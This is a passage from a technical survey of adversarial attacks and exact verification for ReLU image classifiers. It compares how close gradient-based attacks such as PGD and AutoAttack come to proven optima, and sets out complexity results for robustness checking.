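Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The final losses for each image were tightly clustered, with no outliers, although the inputs PGD found were far apart. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much better maxima, but acknowledged that isolated ones could exist. If each random start had a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to such a maximum, all 100,000 starts would miss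 it 37% of the time.

### What each result proves

| Result | Largest margin for class k | Can k outscore j within the radius? | In the example network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds | At least the positive margin found | Yes | At least 1 |
| Attack fails | At least the best margin found, which is zero or negative | Unknown | At least −1 |
| Exact run finishes | Equal to the best margin found | Yes if it is positive, otherwise no | Exactly 1 |
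| Exact run stops early | Between the best margin found and the upper bound | Yes if the lower bound is positive, no if the upper bound is zero or negative, otherwise unknown | Between 1 and 2.5 |

The last two rows assume exact arithmetic and ignore the solver's small tolerance. A successful attack is the easiest result to check, since anyone can run the network on the input and measure its distance from the original. A failed attack shows only that none of the inputs it tried worked. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) calls an attack exact if it always solves the problem to optimality and heuristic otherwise. Any vulnerability a heuristic attack reports is real, but the attack can fail to find one that exists.

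This gives attackers an advantage over defenders. A defender must show that no attack can work, because one working attack is enough to break a defence (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*).

An attack gives a lower bound on the largest margin within a radius, but an upper bound on the minimum distortion. Finding (1, 1) shows that the largest margin within radius 1 is at least 1 and that the minimum distortion, whose true value is 9/11, is at most 1. Attacks also give an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly throughout the radius, because an image counts as robust until some attack succeeds. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network with a proved robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at an l∞ radius of 0.3. AutoAttack lowered the upper bound to 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy is between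 93.32% and 93.96%.

### When one gradient step is optimal

If the margin is a linear function w·x + b, each pixel contributes separately. Under the l∞ norm, the optimal attack moves every pixel as far as allowed in the direction given by the sign of its weight, which is what the one-step method does. Goodfellow and colleagues show that the method is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. At a radius of 0.25, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% for a model that distinguished 3s from 7s.

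With more than two classes, an attack on even a linear classifier needs one run per wrong class, with the margin as the loss. The gradient of cross-entropy mixes all the wrong classes, so a single step may lead to an input that isn't the best for any of them.

A ReLU network is linear wherever no neuron switches on or off. If one linear region contains every allowed input, a single gradient step is optimal there too. In the example network, this holds up to a radius of 0.5, where h₁ and h₂ are always off and the optimum is (−ε, 0). A quick check with interval arithmetic confirms that all three neurons are stable, which proves that the step is optimal. At a radius of 0.55, the same step still gives the best input, but the check no longer proves it because h₁ and h₂ can turn on near the corners.

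Croce and Hein (2018) showed that, for a ReLU network, finding the nearest adversarial input within a single linear region is a linear program, or a convex quadratic program under the l2 norm. Solving this problem in every region would find the exact nearest adversarial input, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the size of the network.

### Local maxima, flat regions and short runs

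Restarts are the usual remedy for local maxima, and they help more when a larger share of starting points leads to a higher maximum. Changing the target class can help more than restarting, because each wrong class has its own margin with different local maxima. Croce and Hein compared untargeted Auto-PGD with five random restarts to runs that targeted nine different classes, one at a time. The targeted version was stronger on 35 of 36 networks for datasets other than MNIST, in one case by 12 percentage points, but it was usually weaker on MNIST.

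Local maxima are also hard to recognise in a ReLU network. On a smooth function, a gradient near zero suggests a peak. *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks* explains that this test fails for ReLU networks because the gradient is constant within each linear region and the peaks lie on the borders between regions. In the one-pixel example from the start, the slope is 10 on one side of the local maximum at 0.6 and −5 on the other, so it never approaches zero. The paper's algorithm therefore restarts from a slightly altered copy of the best input after a series of small improvements.

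In a flat region, the gradient is zero and the attack can't move. If the example network had no h₃, its margin would be −2 + 3h₁ + 3h₂, and both logits would be constant around the original input. Any loss computed from the logits would also be constant there, so switching to a different loss wouldn't help. Random starts would still succeed a quarter of the time. A gradient-free search can also cross a flat region if some of its trial inputs land outside it.

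Too few steps can make an attack fail even from a good start. Suppose PGD starts at (0.6, 0.5) in the example network and moves each coordinate by 0.05 per step. The margin starts at −1.5 and rises by 0.275 per step, so it is still −0.125 after five steps and becomes positive on the sixth. Taking more steps fixes this, but extra restarts of the same length help only if one starts closer to the peak.

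The number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength when the step size is wrong. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step usually levelled off after a few iterations, often with a weaker result than Auto-PGD could reach in the same number of steps. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of 43 networks trained to resist l∞ attacks. Many of the other 11 had misleading gradients.

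### Masked gradients and misleading losses

A network masks its gradients when they give an attack no useful direction even though adversarial examples exist nearby. This would happen in the example network if its last layer were multiplied by 100. The margin at the original input would be −150, so class k would have a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁵, which single-precision arithmetic, used by most networks, rounds to zero. With two classes, the gradient of cross-entropy is this probability times the gradient of the margin, so the cross-entropy gradient would also be zero and the attack would stay where it started. Using the margin as the loss restores the direction, but in this network it only leads back to the local maximum at (−1, 0).

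Larger networks have the same problem. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 79.67%, while the targeted DLR loss cut it to 41.16%. Croce and Hein also showed that dividing this network's logits by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective without changing any predictions. Defensive distillation, an early defence, appeared strong because of this effect. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) reduced the inputs to the softmax, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and succeeded on 96.4% of images.

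Other kinds of masking need an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for a particular defence. Athalye and colleagues describe three kinds and a remedy for each:

- Some defences include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding each pixel to a few grey levels. The attack runs the real defence forwards, but uses a smooth substitute for that step when it computes the gradient.
- Random defences give a different gradient each time. The attack averages the gradient over many random draws.
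- Defences that run a long internal loop can make gradients vanish or explode. The attack searches over a new set of variables chosen to bypass the loop.

Restarts help little with any of these, because the gradient is unreliable wherever the search begins. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partially. An exact method doesn't follow gradients, so masking can't make it fail in the same way, but it needs every part of the defence written as constraints.

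Masking often leaves at least one of five signs: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, random guesses find adversarial examples that gradients miss, an attack without gradients beats one that uses them, success doesn't rise with the radius, or success stays below 100% when the radius is unlimited. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers now treat these signs as a conclusive test, although some masked networks show none of them. In Croce and Hein's tests, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did at least as well as each of the gradient-based parts of AutoAttack on all nine MNIST networks, which suggests that gradients were unreliable there.

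A loss can also be highest at an input the model classifies correctly, even when the radius contains one it misclassifies. Robey and colleagues showed that this can happen with cross-entropy when there are many classes. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found similar faults in the losses researchers had used to test their own defences. More restarts or steps can't fix such an attack. It needs a loss whose higher values always mean a stronger attack, and if that loss is hard to differentiate, a search without gradients may optimise it better.

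Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 published defences, nearly all of which the developers had already tested with adaptive attacks. They conclude that no automatic procedure can replace attacks designed specifically for each defence.

### Scale and current practice

Attacks can test networks far too large for any exact method, because the computation for one gradient step grows roughly in proportion to the size of the network. At its standard settings, AutoAttack uses fewer than 8,000 forward passes and about 2,000 backward passes per image. Croce and Hein ran it on classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of large photographs in 1,000 classes. Attacks also work with activation functions that have no exact MILP encoding.

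A suboptimal adversarial example is often good enough, because an attacker or a researcher who wants to refute a claim of robustness only needs the network to make a mistake. Croce and Hein tested 49 networks without random components and, for all but one, found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them and 30 points for eight. It was only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, for the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on PGD examples.

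AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robust models, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Croce and Hein proposed it as a "minimal test" for new defences, and a defence that passes it may still fail against an adaptive attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats advice from 2019 to use adaptive attacks, apply several kinds of attack and check that each has converged. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adaptive attacks continue to break new defences. Models trained on adversarial examples still resist attacks in practice, but the paper finds no defence that satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

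A weak attack can still be adequate for comparing models. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) repeated its PGD tests with three random starts per image. Success rates rose for both types of model, but the same type remained more vulnerable. The success rates are less reliable than the ranking because they depend on how thorough the search is.

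An attack's results can also depend on its software implementation. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks, giving each attack the same limit on forward and backward passes. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% for "optimality" in one library and 26% in another. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Their score compares each attack with the best results from all the attacks they tested, so even a score of 100% would not prove that an adversarial example was optimal.

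## How close do gradient-based attacks come to the optimum?

There are two ways to measure how far an attack falls short of the optimum. One is the gap in margin at a fixed radius, which is the largest possible margin minus the largest the attack finds. The other, used for the minimum-distortion problem, is how much farther the attack's nearest adversarial example is from the input than the true nearest one. An attack can have a small gap by one measure and a large gap by the other.

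For example, PGD only moves left when it starts from (0, 0) on the example network. It finds the largest margin exactly for radii up to 0.6, but it doesn't reach a tie until a distance of 3. The minimum distortion is 9/11, so its excess distance is 267%. Conversely, an attack that finds the nearest tie, at (9/11, 9/11), has no excess distance, but the margin there is 0, while the largest margin within radius 1 is 1.

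How much extra distance an attack needs to make up a shortfall in margin depends on how steeply the largest margin rises with the radius. Suppose the minimum distortion is 0.1 and an attack's best margin is 0.05 below the largest possible at every radius. If the largest margin rises by 10 per unit of radius, the attack needs an extra distance of 0.005, which is 5% of the minimum. If it rises by only 0.5 per unit, the attack needs an extra 0.1, which doubles the distance.

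### Excess distance on small networks

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, compared the distortions found by the Carlini–Wagner attack with proven minimum distortions on two small MNIST networks, each with three layers of 24 neurons. They trained one network normally and the other on PGD adversarial examples. Ten images with nine wrong classes each gave 90 problems per network and norm. For each problem, they started from the attack's result and ran Reluplex repeatedly, halving the interval containing the minimum distortion until it was less than 0.001 wide.

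| Network and norm | Runs finished | Attack's mean distance | Proved minimum | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, l∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| PGD-trained, l∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, l1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| PGD-trained, l1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Six finished runs are too few to say much about the third row. In the first row, the figure of 11.6% covers only the finished problems, where the adversarial examples were closer to the original images on average. The attack's mean distance over all 90 problems was 0.063, so the 52 unfinished ones must have averaged about 0.078, nearly twice the average for the finished ones.

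Some errors were also much larger than the averages. In many cases the proved nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found, and an attack that did badly on an image for one wrong class often did badly for the others. In the worst cases, gradient descent had started by moving away from the nearest adversarial example. A small step towards that example was enough to correct the attack, but random steps made little difference. Random restarts may therefore not help much, since they depend on a random step happening to go in the right direction.

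Croce and Hein made a similar comparison in 2018 under the l2 norm, using 50 MNIST images and two networks with 50 and 65 hidden neurons. Besides the Carlini–Wagner attack, they tested L-BFGS, the method Szegedy and colleagues had used, and DeepFool, a fast attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest boundary between classes. The table shows how much the distance found by each attack exceeds the proved minimum.

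| Attack | 50 neurons, mean | 50 neurons, worst | 65 neurons, mean | 65 neurons, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 2.7% | 45% | 6.9% | 45% |
| DeepFool | 12% | 61% | 14% | 60% |
| L-BFGS | 27% | 129% | 1.8% | 35% |
| Region sampling | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Croce and Hein's own attack, region sampling, picks random points near the best adversarial examples found so far and solves the problem exactly within each point's linear region. It matched the proven minimum on every image in about two seconds or less, while their implementation of the exact method took more than 1,000 seconds.

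L-BFGS was the worst of the four attacks on one network, but the best of the three older attacks on the other. An evaluator who doesn't know in advance which attack will work best on a network can run several and keep the adversarial example closest to the original input.

### A pool of attacks against exact minima

Marro and Lombardi tested this approach on a much larger scale, with about 2,300 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset they trained three architectures in three ways, giving nine networks with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. They ran seven attacks on every image, including PGD, Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and random noise, and kept the adversarial example closest to the original in the l∞ norm. They then used MIPVerify to search for the smallest possible distance.

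| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean excess distance, strong settings | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| Mean excess distance, faster settings | 4.65% | 2.04% |
| Results within 1/255 of the minimum, strong settings | 79.8% | 98.4% |
| Problems excluded because MIPVerify did not finish | 11.95% | 16.30% |

The threshold of 1/255, one grey level in an 8-bit image, is lenient when the distances are small. If the true minimum is 2/255 and the attack finds 2.9/255, the result passes even though its distance is 45% larger than the minimum.

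The errors were also predictable. A straight line relating the attack's distance to the true one explained more than 99% of the variation on both datasets, so Marro and Lombardi suggest using such a line to correct the attack's result. If a pool's distance were always 10% too large, for instance, dividing it by 1.1 would give the exact distance. A corrected distance may be too low, though, so unlike the attack's own distance, it is not an upper bound on the minimum distortion.

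Adding more attacks to the pool helped less and less. On MNIST, three well-chosen attacks predicted the distance almost as well as all seven, and dropping random noise and the one-step gradient method made almost no difference.

The excluded problems could change the averages. If the pool's adversarial examples were 20% farther away than the optimum on the unsolved MNIST problems, the overall mean would be about 6% instead of 4.09%. Marro and Lombardi also dropped every image on which MIPVerify crashed in at least one setting. Nobody knows how close the attacks came to the optimum in these excluded cases, but the unfinished runs of Carlini and colleagues suggest that the cases aren't a random sample. The networks were also weak classifiers by current standards, with accuracies of 84% to 96% on MNIST and 32% to 56% on CIFAR-10.

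The exact runs and strong attacks took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster, while the faster attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer. Marro and Lombardi published all the adversarial examples, exact and approximate, as a dataset called UG100. Anyone with a new attack can compare its results with the proved minima without repeating the exact runs.

### Adversarial examples that PGD missed

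An evaluation at a fixed radius usually reports how many images an attack can get misclassified, so the relevant error is the number of vulnerable images the attack misses. Tjeng and colleagues measured this error on four MNIST networks with the same architecture, each trained to resist attacks at a different l∞ radius. Their verifier determined whether each test image was vulnerable, which gave exact error rates for the whole test set.

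| Radius | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact worst-case error | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The last column leaves out images that the network gets wrong without any attack, since PGD has nothing to find there. At a radius of 0.1, PGD underestimates the error rate by only 0.27 percentage points, but it missed about one in nine of the images that an attacker could make the network misclassify.

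PGD failed to find an adversarial example far more often when the nearest one lay just inside the radius. The largest margin is then barely positive, and the adversarial inputs may occupy such a small part of the region that few starting points lead to them. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a network trained to have many adversarial examples at this distance would seem robust when tested with PGD, even though it wasn't.

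Their results on a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs were similar. PGD missed between 18% and 23% of the vulnerable images. The figure is a range because the verifier ran out of time on a few images. On average, only about 1,900 of the network's neurons were unstable.

These figures probably overstate the weakness of current attacks. Tjeng and colleagues' analysis of the misses used PGD with a single random start, whereas a modern evaluation would use restarts, several target classes and more than one loss. AutoAttack's estimate of robust accuracy, for example, was at most 0.64 percentage points off on the MNIST network whose robust accuracy had been proved.

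### Comparing margins directly

GAMS's *Speed vs. Guarantees* (2025) reports one of the few tests that compare margins at a fixed radius. GAMS sells the modelling software used in the test, so it has an interest in the result. The test covered 30 MNIST networks, with one to five hidden layers of 10 to 60 neurons, but only one image. The radius was 0.1 under the l∞ norm, and the wrong class was the one with the second-highest score.

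The exact runs used the big-M formulation. The alternative replaces the on/off variable of each neuron with a complementarity condition:

- h ≥ 0
- h − z ≥ 0
- h·(h − z) = 0

A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so either h = 0 and the neuron is off, or h = z and it is on. This encoding is as exact as big-M, and any solution to it gives an actual input and the network's true margin on that input. However, the product makes the problem nonlinear and nonconvex. GAMS passed it to CONOPT, a local solver that improves a solution until it finds nothing better nearby. CONOPT proves no upper bound on the optimum, so it gives the same guarantees as a gradient-based attack.

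The median time was 12.12 seconds for the exact runs and 0.227 seconds for the local solver. The means were much further apart, at 1,004 seconds and 0.413 seconds, because seven exact runs reached the time limit of 4,000 seconds. For 26 of the 30 networks, the two methods agreed on whether the margin was positive.

That count mixes finished and unfinished runs. In all 23 finished runs, the exact margin had the same sign as the local solver's. The two margins were equal to five decimal places in 11 of these runs, and in most of the others the local solver fell short by less than 0.25. Its largest shortfall, 1.20, was on the smallest network, which had a single layer of ten neurons and where the exact run took 0.13 seconds.

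All four disagreements occurred among the seven runs that timed out. GAMS minimises the correct logit minus the wrong one, so the signs here are reversed to match the definition of the margin.

| Hidden layers × neurons | Exact run, best margin at 4,000 s | Local solver, one start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 60 | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 | −5.49 |
| 4 × 50 | 7.70 | 7.70 |
| 4 × 60 | −7.56 | 1.82 |
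| 5 × 40 | 1.40 | 4.99 |
| 5 × 50 | −14.42 | 1.78 |
| 5 × 60 | −5.56 | 3.79 |

The middle column gives the largest margins found before the time limit. GAMS calls them bounds, but they cannot be upper bounds, because in four cases the local solver found an input with a larger margin. The true largest margin is unknown for these seven networks, because neither of the searches compared in the table proved its result optimal.

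On the 4 × 40 network, the local solver missed an attack that the exact run had found. GAMS then restarted it from points spread evenly over the allowed region. The second start found an adversarial example and the fifth reached a margin of 1.96, all in less than five seconds. GAMS stopped restarting once it had matched the exact run's result, but that result had not been proved optimal, so another start might have found a stronger attack.

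### Walking between linear regions

Some methods treat the network as piecewise linear, as the exact formulation does, but don't prove that their result is optimal. *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks* (2024) fixes each neuron in the on/off state it has at the current input, then solves the resulting linear program to find the best input in that linear region. It then steps slightly past that input in the same direction, into the next region, and repeats until the margin stops improving.

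On the example network, a walk that starts at (0, 0) goes to the left edge and stops at a margin of −1, just as PGD does. The method therefore takes its first starting point from the big-M relaxation, which reaches its maximum at every point on the right-hand edge. If the relaxation returns (1, 0.5), where h₁ is on and h₂ is off, solving one linear program leads to the optimum at (1, 1). To find later starting points, the method forces neurons in the relaxation to switch state one at a time, and walks from each new solution.

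*Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks* compared the walk with Gurobi on optimal adversary problems for 50 MNIST images. The network had two layers of 500 neurons, the l1 radius was 5, and the time limit was one hour per image. The walk's margin was at least 1% better for 68% of the images, and Gurobi's was at least 1% better for 30%. For 10% of the images, only the walk found an adversarial example. Gurobi may not have finished within the hour, so these results don't show how close either method came to the largest margin.

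Even linear programs become slow on large networks. In tests on random networks, the walk completed about 2,900 local searches per hour on the smallest network and only three on the largest. A December 2025 sequel, also titled *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks*, returns to gradient steps, which take far less computation. One version calculates the distance to the next bend in the function and adjusts steps that would cross too few linear regions. This helps in deep networks, where gradients can become so small that ordinary steps hardly move the input.

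In the sequel, each method ran for two hours on random, untrained networks with up to eight layers of 10,000 neurons. The linear-programming walk did best on the shallowest and narrowest networks, and the gradient methods overtook it as the networks grew. The gradient methods were compared only with the walk, which had beaten Gurobi earlier, and not directly with a MILP solver. The sequel gave no upper bound on the optimum for any of the networks, so the gradient methods could be near the optimum on the largest networks or far below it.

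### Attacks guided by branch and bound

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, use a verifier's bounds to decide where to look for adversarial examples. Ordinary branch and bound often works on the case with the highest upper bound, which leads to a broad, shallow search tree. Their method, BaB-Attack, goes deep quickly instead:

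1. Run PGD from many random starts and keep a pool of near misses, meaning inputs whose margins are just below zero.
2. Split several neurons at once, bound all the resulting cases on a GPU and discard any that cannot contain an adversarial example. Pick some of the rest at random, favouring those with high upper bounds, and split them again.
3. Pass the most promising cases to a MILP solver. To make them smaller, also fix neurons that have the same on/off state in nearly all the near misses.
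4. In parallel, take a single near miss, free only the neurons on which the pool disagrees, and let the MILP solver look for a better combination.

Most of the gain came from step 4. On one MNIST network, the guided search in step 2 found 6 adversarial examples. Adding the shortcut in step 3 raised this to 10, and adding step 4 instead raised it to 31. All the steps together found 32.

Zhang and colleagues tested only hard images. They began with 10,000 test images per network and removed any that the network misclassified, that α,β-CROWN proved safe, or for which strong attacks found an adversarial example. These attacks were AutoAttack and two versions of PGD with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts. BaB-Attack and a MILP solver then each ran for up to an hour on each remaining image.

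| Network | Broken by strong attacks | Unresolved | Broken by MILP solver | Broken by BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 1,576 | 47 | 20 | 20 |
| MNIST B | 2,271 | 616 | 20 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10 C | 1,664 | 151 | 3 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 D | 1,643 | 265 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2,069 | 914 | 3 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 F | 4,207 | 1,207 | 9 | 26 |

On the images it broke, BaB-Attack averaged 36 to 167 seconds, compared with 66 to 2,210 seconds for the MILP solver. It also reached higher margins than the other attacks on images that no method broke, so those attacks had not found the largest margin there either.

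The table also gives bounds on the share of vulnerable images that the strong attacks missed. On network A, the attacks broke 1,576 images and missed at least 20, or 1.3% of the vulnerable ones. If all 47 unresolved images were vulnerable, the attacks would have missed 2.9%. The range is much wider for network F, from a proven 0.6% to 22% if all 1,207 unresolved images were vulnerable.

BaB-Attack is too slow to replace ordinary attacks, and Zhang and colleagues recommend it only for images that faster attacks and verifiers leave unresolved. Zhang reported in the talk *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks* that BaB-Attack had become part of α,β-CROWN.

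### When an attack is a good enough estimate

The evidence supports using a varied pool of attacks to estimate average distances on small networks like those in UG100, where the typical error was a few percent. It also supports using strong attacks to estimate robust accuracy when a verifier can decide most of the images on which the attacks fail, as on network A.

These figures are harder to extend to large networks, because an attack that finds every optimum on small networks can miss it on larger ones. Croce and Hein's region-sampling attack found every optimum on networks with 50 and 65 hidden neurons. On a PGD-trained network with 1,024 hidden neurons, the Carlini–Wagner attack found changes that were smaller by more than 5% on 79 of 1,000 images, and in one case less than half the size. Six more rounds of region sampling, each starting from the previous result, found a smaller change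 than Carlini–Wagner on only 24 of those 79 images.

A larger network generally has more linear regions, and so more places for a search to get stuck. The published comparisons are also mostly on networks on which a solver can finish, and these tend to be small or to have mostly stable neurons. A network with few unstable neurons is closer to linear within the radius, so it is easier to attack as well as to verify. However, the tightly clustered losses that Mądry and colleagues found suggest that PGD may be reliable on some larger networks too.

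For large image classifiers, researchers can only compare attacks with one another. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) run a large pool of attacks on each image and use the closest adversarial example found as the reference. They then choose small groups of attacks that come close to this reference within a fixed number of passes through the network. Of 13 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet defences, the groups at least matched AutoAttack on 12 under the l2 norm and up to 10 under l∞. So AutoAttack can be improved on, but the reference has the same limit as the one Cinà and colleagues used, because every attack in the pool may miss the same adversarial example, as happened on network A.

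How much an attack's error matters also depends on how far outside the radius its nearest adversarial example is. Suppose the radius is 0.1 and the nearest example found by a pool of attacks is at a distance of 0.103. If that distance is 4% too large, which is about average for MNIST in Marro and Lombardi's tests, the true minimum is 0.099 and the image is vulnerable, so an exact run is needed to check. If the nearest example found is at 0.2 instead, the image is probably safe, because that distance would have to be at least 100% too large for the image to be vulnerable, and the worst Carlini–Wagner result in Croce and Hein's comparison with exact minima was 45%.

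## How hard is the problem, and how large a network can be handled?

Branch and bound may have to examine 2ⁿ cases for a network with n unstable neurons. Good bounds usually reduce that number greatly, but complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no exact method is fast on every network.

Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether a ReLU classifier misclassifies any input within the given radius is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a "yes" has a proof that can be checked quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Here the proof is the adversarial example itself, and checking it takes one run of the network. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of NP. Most researchers expect that no such method exists, although nobody has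 proved it.

The opposite problem, proving that an image is safe, is coNP-complete. One adversarial example quickly refutes a claim of safety, but no known form of proof is always short when the claim is true. The search tree behind a proof of safety can therefore be exponentially large.

Marro and Lombardi assume that every input fits in a fixed number of bits and that different inputs are at least some minimum distance apart. Digital images and 32-bit numbers meet both conditions. Their result covers the l∞ norm and the other usual norms, and both targeted and untargeted attacks.

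The optimal adversary problem is at least as hard as the yes/no question, because solving it gives the largest margin, whose sign determines the answer. In theory it isn't much harder, since a binary search needs only three or four yes/no queries for each additional decimal digit of the margin.

Training a robust network is harder still, because the weights must work for every input within the radius, whereas an attacker needs only one input that fools the network. Marro and Lombardi prove that finding such weights, even for a single image, is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which places it among the hardest problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ. Researchers believe these problems would stay hard even for a computer that could answer any NP question instantly. Marro and Lombardi see this difficulty as one reason attacks keep breaking new defences.

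### A logic formula written as a network

The usual way to prove a problem NP-hard is to show that it can express another problem known to be NP-hard. For ReLU networks, the other problem is often 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", each with three terms, and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a compact translation that uses four ReLUs per clause. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. A term has the value x if it is the variable itself and 1 − x if it is the variable's negation. A clause whose terms have values t₁, t₂ and t₃ adds the following to the network's output:

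⅔·[ReLU(t₁ − ½) + ReLU(t₂ − ½) + ReLU(t₃ − ½)] − ReLU((t₁ + t₂ + t₃)/3 − ⅓)

| True terms in the clause | First part | Last ReLU | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A satisfied clause therefore adds exactly one third to the output, however many of its terms are true, and a failed clause adds nothing. If the formula has m clauses and the fewest that can fail is u, the best whole-number input gives an output of (m − u)/3.

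The network also accepts fractions, so the proof must show that they can't produce a higher output than whole numbers. Setting every input to ½, for example, makes each clause contribute −1/6. In general, rounding every input to the nearest whole number never lowers the output. Suppose an input is a distance δ from its nearest whole number. Using the fraction instead of the whole number subtracts δ/3 from the output for each appearance of the variable in the formula. It can add to the output only through clauses that fail after rounding, by at most δ/3 per appearance. Those appearances are only some of the total, so the amount added never exceeds the amount subtracted. The maximum over all inputs is therefore (m − u)/3.

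With three variables, there are eight clauses that use each variable once, and any choice of values makes exactly one of them false. The network for all eight has 32 ReLUs, and its maximum is therefore 7/3. Soltanalian also built networks for 18 random formulas, with 72 to 188 ReLUs each, and a MILP solver found the predicted maximum every time, up to rounding error.

To turn this network into an optimal adversary problem, let its output be the wrong logit f_k and let the correct logit f_j be the constant m/3 − 1/6. Let the original input be ½ in every coordinate and the l∞ radius be ½, so that the allowed inputs fill the whole box. The largest margin is then 1/6 − u/3. If the formula is satisfiable, u is 0 and the margin is 1/6; otherwise the margin is at most −1/6. A program that could quickly find the sign of the largest margin for any network could therefore quickly decide whether any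 3-SAT formula is satisfiable. The network needs only one hidden layer, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks.

### Random noise does not remove the hard cases

Some problems have hard cases so finely tuned that adding a little random noise makes them easy. This explains why the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, is fast in practice although contrived problems can make it take exponentially long. Trained weights are never perfectly tuned, so one might hope that the hard cases for neural networks are just as fragile.

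Soltanalian shows that noise alone can't guarantee this. In the proof, an opponent chooses the network, and then independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) shifts every weight and bias. If an exact verifier ran in polynomial time on average over the noise, for every network the opponent could choose, then every problem in NP would have a fast randomised algorithm, which few researchers expect.

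The proof needs formulas that are either satisfiable or far from it, meaning that at least a tenth of the clauses must fail. An earlier theorem says that telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard. For a formula with m clauses, the corresponding network has a maximum of m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 0.3m if it is far from satisfiable. A threshold halfway between leaves a gap of m/60, or about 0.017m, on each side. Wherever the input lies, the noise moves the output by no more than about 0.009m on average, so it rarely moves the maximum across the threshold. The probability that it changes the right answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is 0.03% for 64 clauses.

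The argument depends on that wide gap. If only one clause had to fail, the gap would be 1/6 on each side regardless of m, and the same amount of noise could exceed it in a formula with about 20 clauses.

Because the gap is wide, even approximating the maximum closely is hard. A fast method that always came within 5% of this network's maximum would distinguish m/3 from 0.3m, and so would solve an NP-hard problem.

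### Few inputs or narrow layers

If the network is restricted to few inputs, a program could list all its linear regions and solve a linear program in each. A network with d inputs and L hidden layers of n neurons has at most about n^(L·d) regions. This bound is polynomial in n for fixed d and L, but the exponent grows quickly as inputs and layers are added.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that, under standard assumptions, no method can keep d out of the exponent of n, even for a single hidden layer. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that 3-SAT takes exponential time, listing the regions is essentially the best possible method in the worst case. Fixing the number of inputs doesn't help if the depth can grow, because the number of layers then has to stay in the exponent.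 They show that approximating a network's maximum to within any constant factor is NP-hard.

The worst-case bound is a poor predictor of the work needed for the collision-avoidance networks in the earlier sections. These networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the formula gives about 50³⁰, or 10⁵¹, regions. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, α,β-CROWN completed a whole benchmark of these networks by examining 7.2 million cases.

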